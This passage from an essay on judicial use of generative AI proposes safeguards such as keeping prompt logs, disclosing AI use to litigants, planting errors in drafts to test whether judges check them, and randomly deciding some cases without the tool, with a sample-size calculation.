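Logs of prompts and outputs could show whether a judge used a chatbot to edit his reasons or to invent them, which the appeal judges in Esquel could not determine. Brazil's resolution requires courts to record automatically in their internal systems when generative AI has helped write a judicial act. Under the AI Act, high-risk tools must keep logs, and the organisations using them must preserve those logs for at least six months.

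Keeping the logs for six months is too short for appeals. The Colombian Constitutional Court ruled on Padilla's use of ChatGPT about a year and a half after his judgment. A court would have to keep the logs until nobody can challenge the judgment, and let another judge read them when a party raises a specific doubt.

Parties cannot contest AI's influence on a judgment unless they are told about it. Brazil lets judges decide whether to mention AI in a judgment. In the CNJ survey, 62.1 percent of judges who use AI never disclose it and 5.5 percent always do. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk tools for decisions about people to inform those people. This requirement should apply to many litigants from December 2027.

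A bare notice takes little work, but the parties could do more with the text itself. A court could send them the AI summary of the facts before the judge decides, so the buyer could object that it omits the message about the car's "history". This would add a round of submissions. California's tentative rulings already give parties something similar.

### Tests of the reviewer and the tool

A court can test whether judges check drafts by planting errors in some and counting how many the judges find. Airports test security screeners this way, using software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and then alerts the screener that the weapon was not real. The errors in a draft might be a wrong date, an invented concession or a missing witness. Such a test targets automation bias directly, and no court appears to have tried it.

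A planted error could end up in a real judgment, so the system would have to reveal it before the judge could sign. The court could instead use closed cases, but judges would then know that nothing depends on their answers. Judges would also want assurance that nobody will use the results to discipline or rank them. The results would be too imprecise for ranking anyway. If a judge catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent, so a court should pool results across many judges. The method also works only for errors that someone can clearly identify, so a judge could miss a slightly slanted description of a witness without the test detecting it.

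The last safeguard is to decide a random share of cases without the tool. This is meant to detect a shift in outcomes that no single judgment would reveal, and it keeps judges in practice at writing reasons. The parties in those cases may wait longer, and some may object to a lottery, though they get the ordinary procedure that everyone had before. Dane County and four counties in Utah did this with risk scores. No court appears to have done it with drafts, since Pakistan's trial randomised judges rather than cases.

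The number of cases needed is large but not forbidding. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the claimants' success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a change from 50 to 55 percent, *n* is about 1,560. If a court withholds the draft in one case in ten, it needs roughly 870 cases without drafts and 7,800 with them. A court with thousands of similar flight or debt claims could reach those numbers within a year or two, but a small criminal court never would.

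A court could learn more from the same cases if the tool drafted a ruling in every one and the court withheld the draft from judges in the cases chosen to be decided without it, as Dane County did with its scores. Comparing the withheld drafts with the judges' own decisions in those cases would give the baseline needed to calculate *J*, the share of disagreements in which judges give way to a draft.
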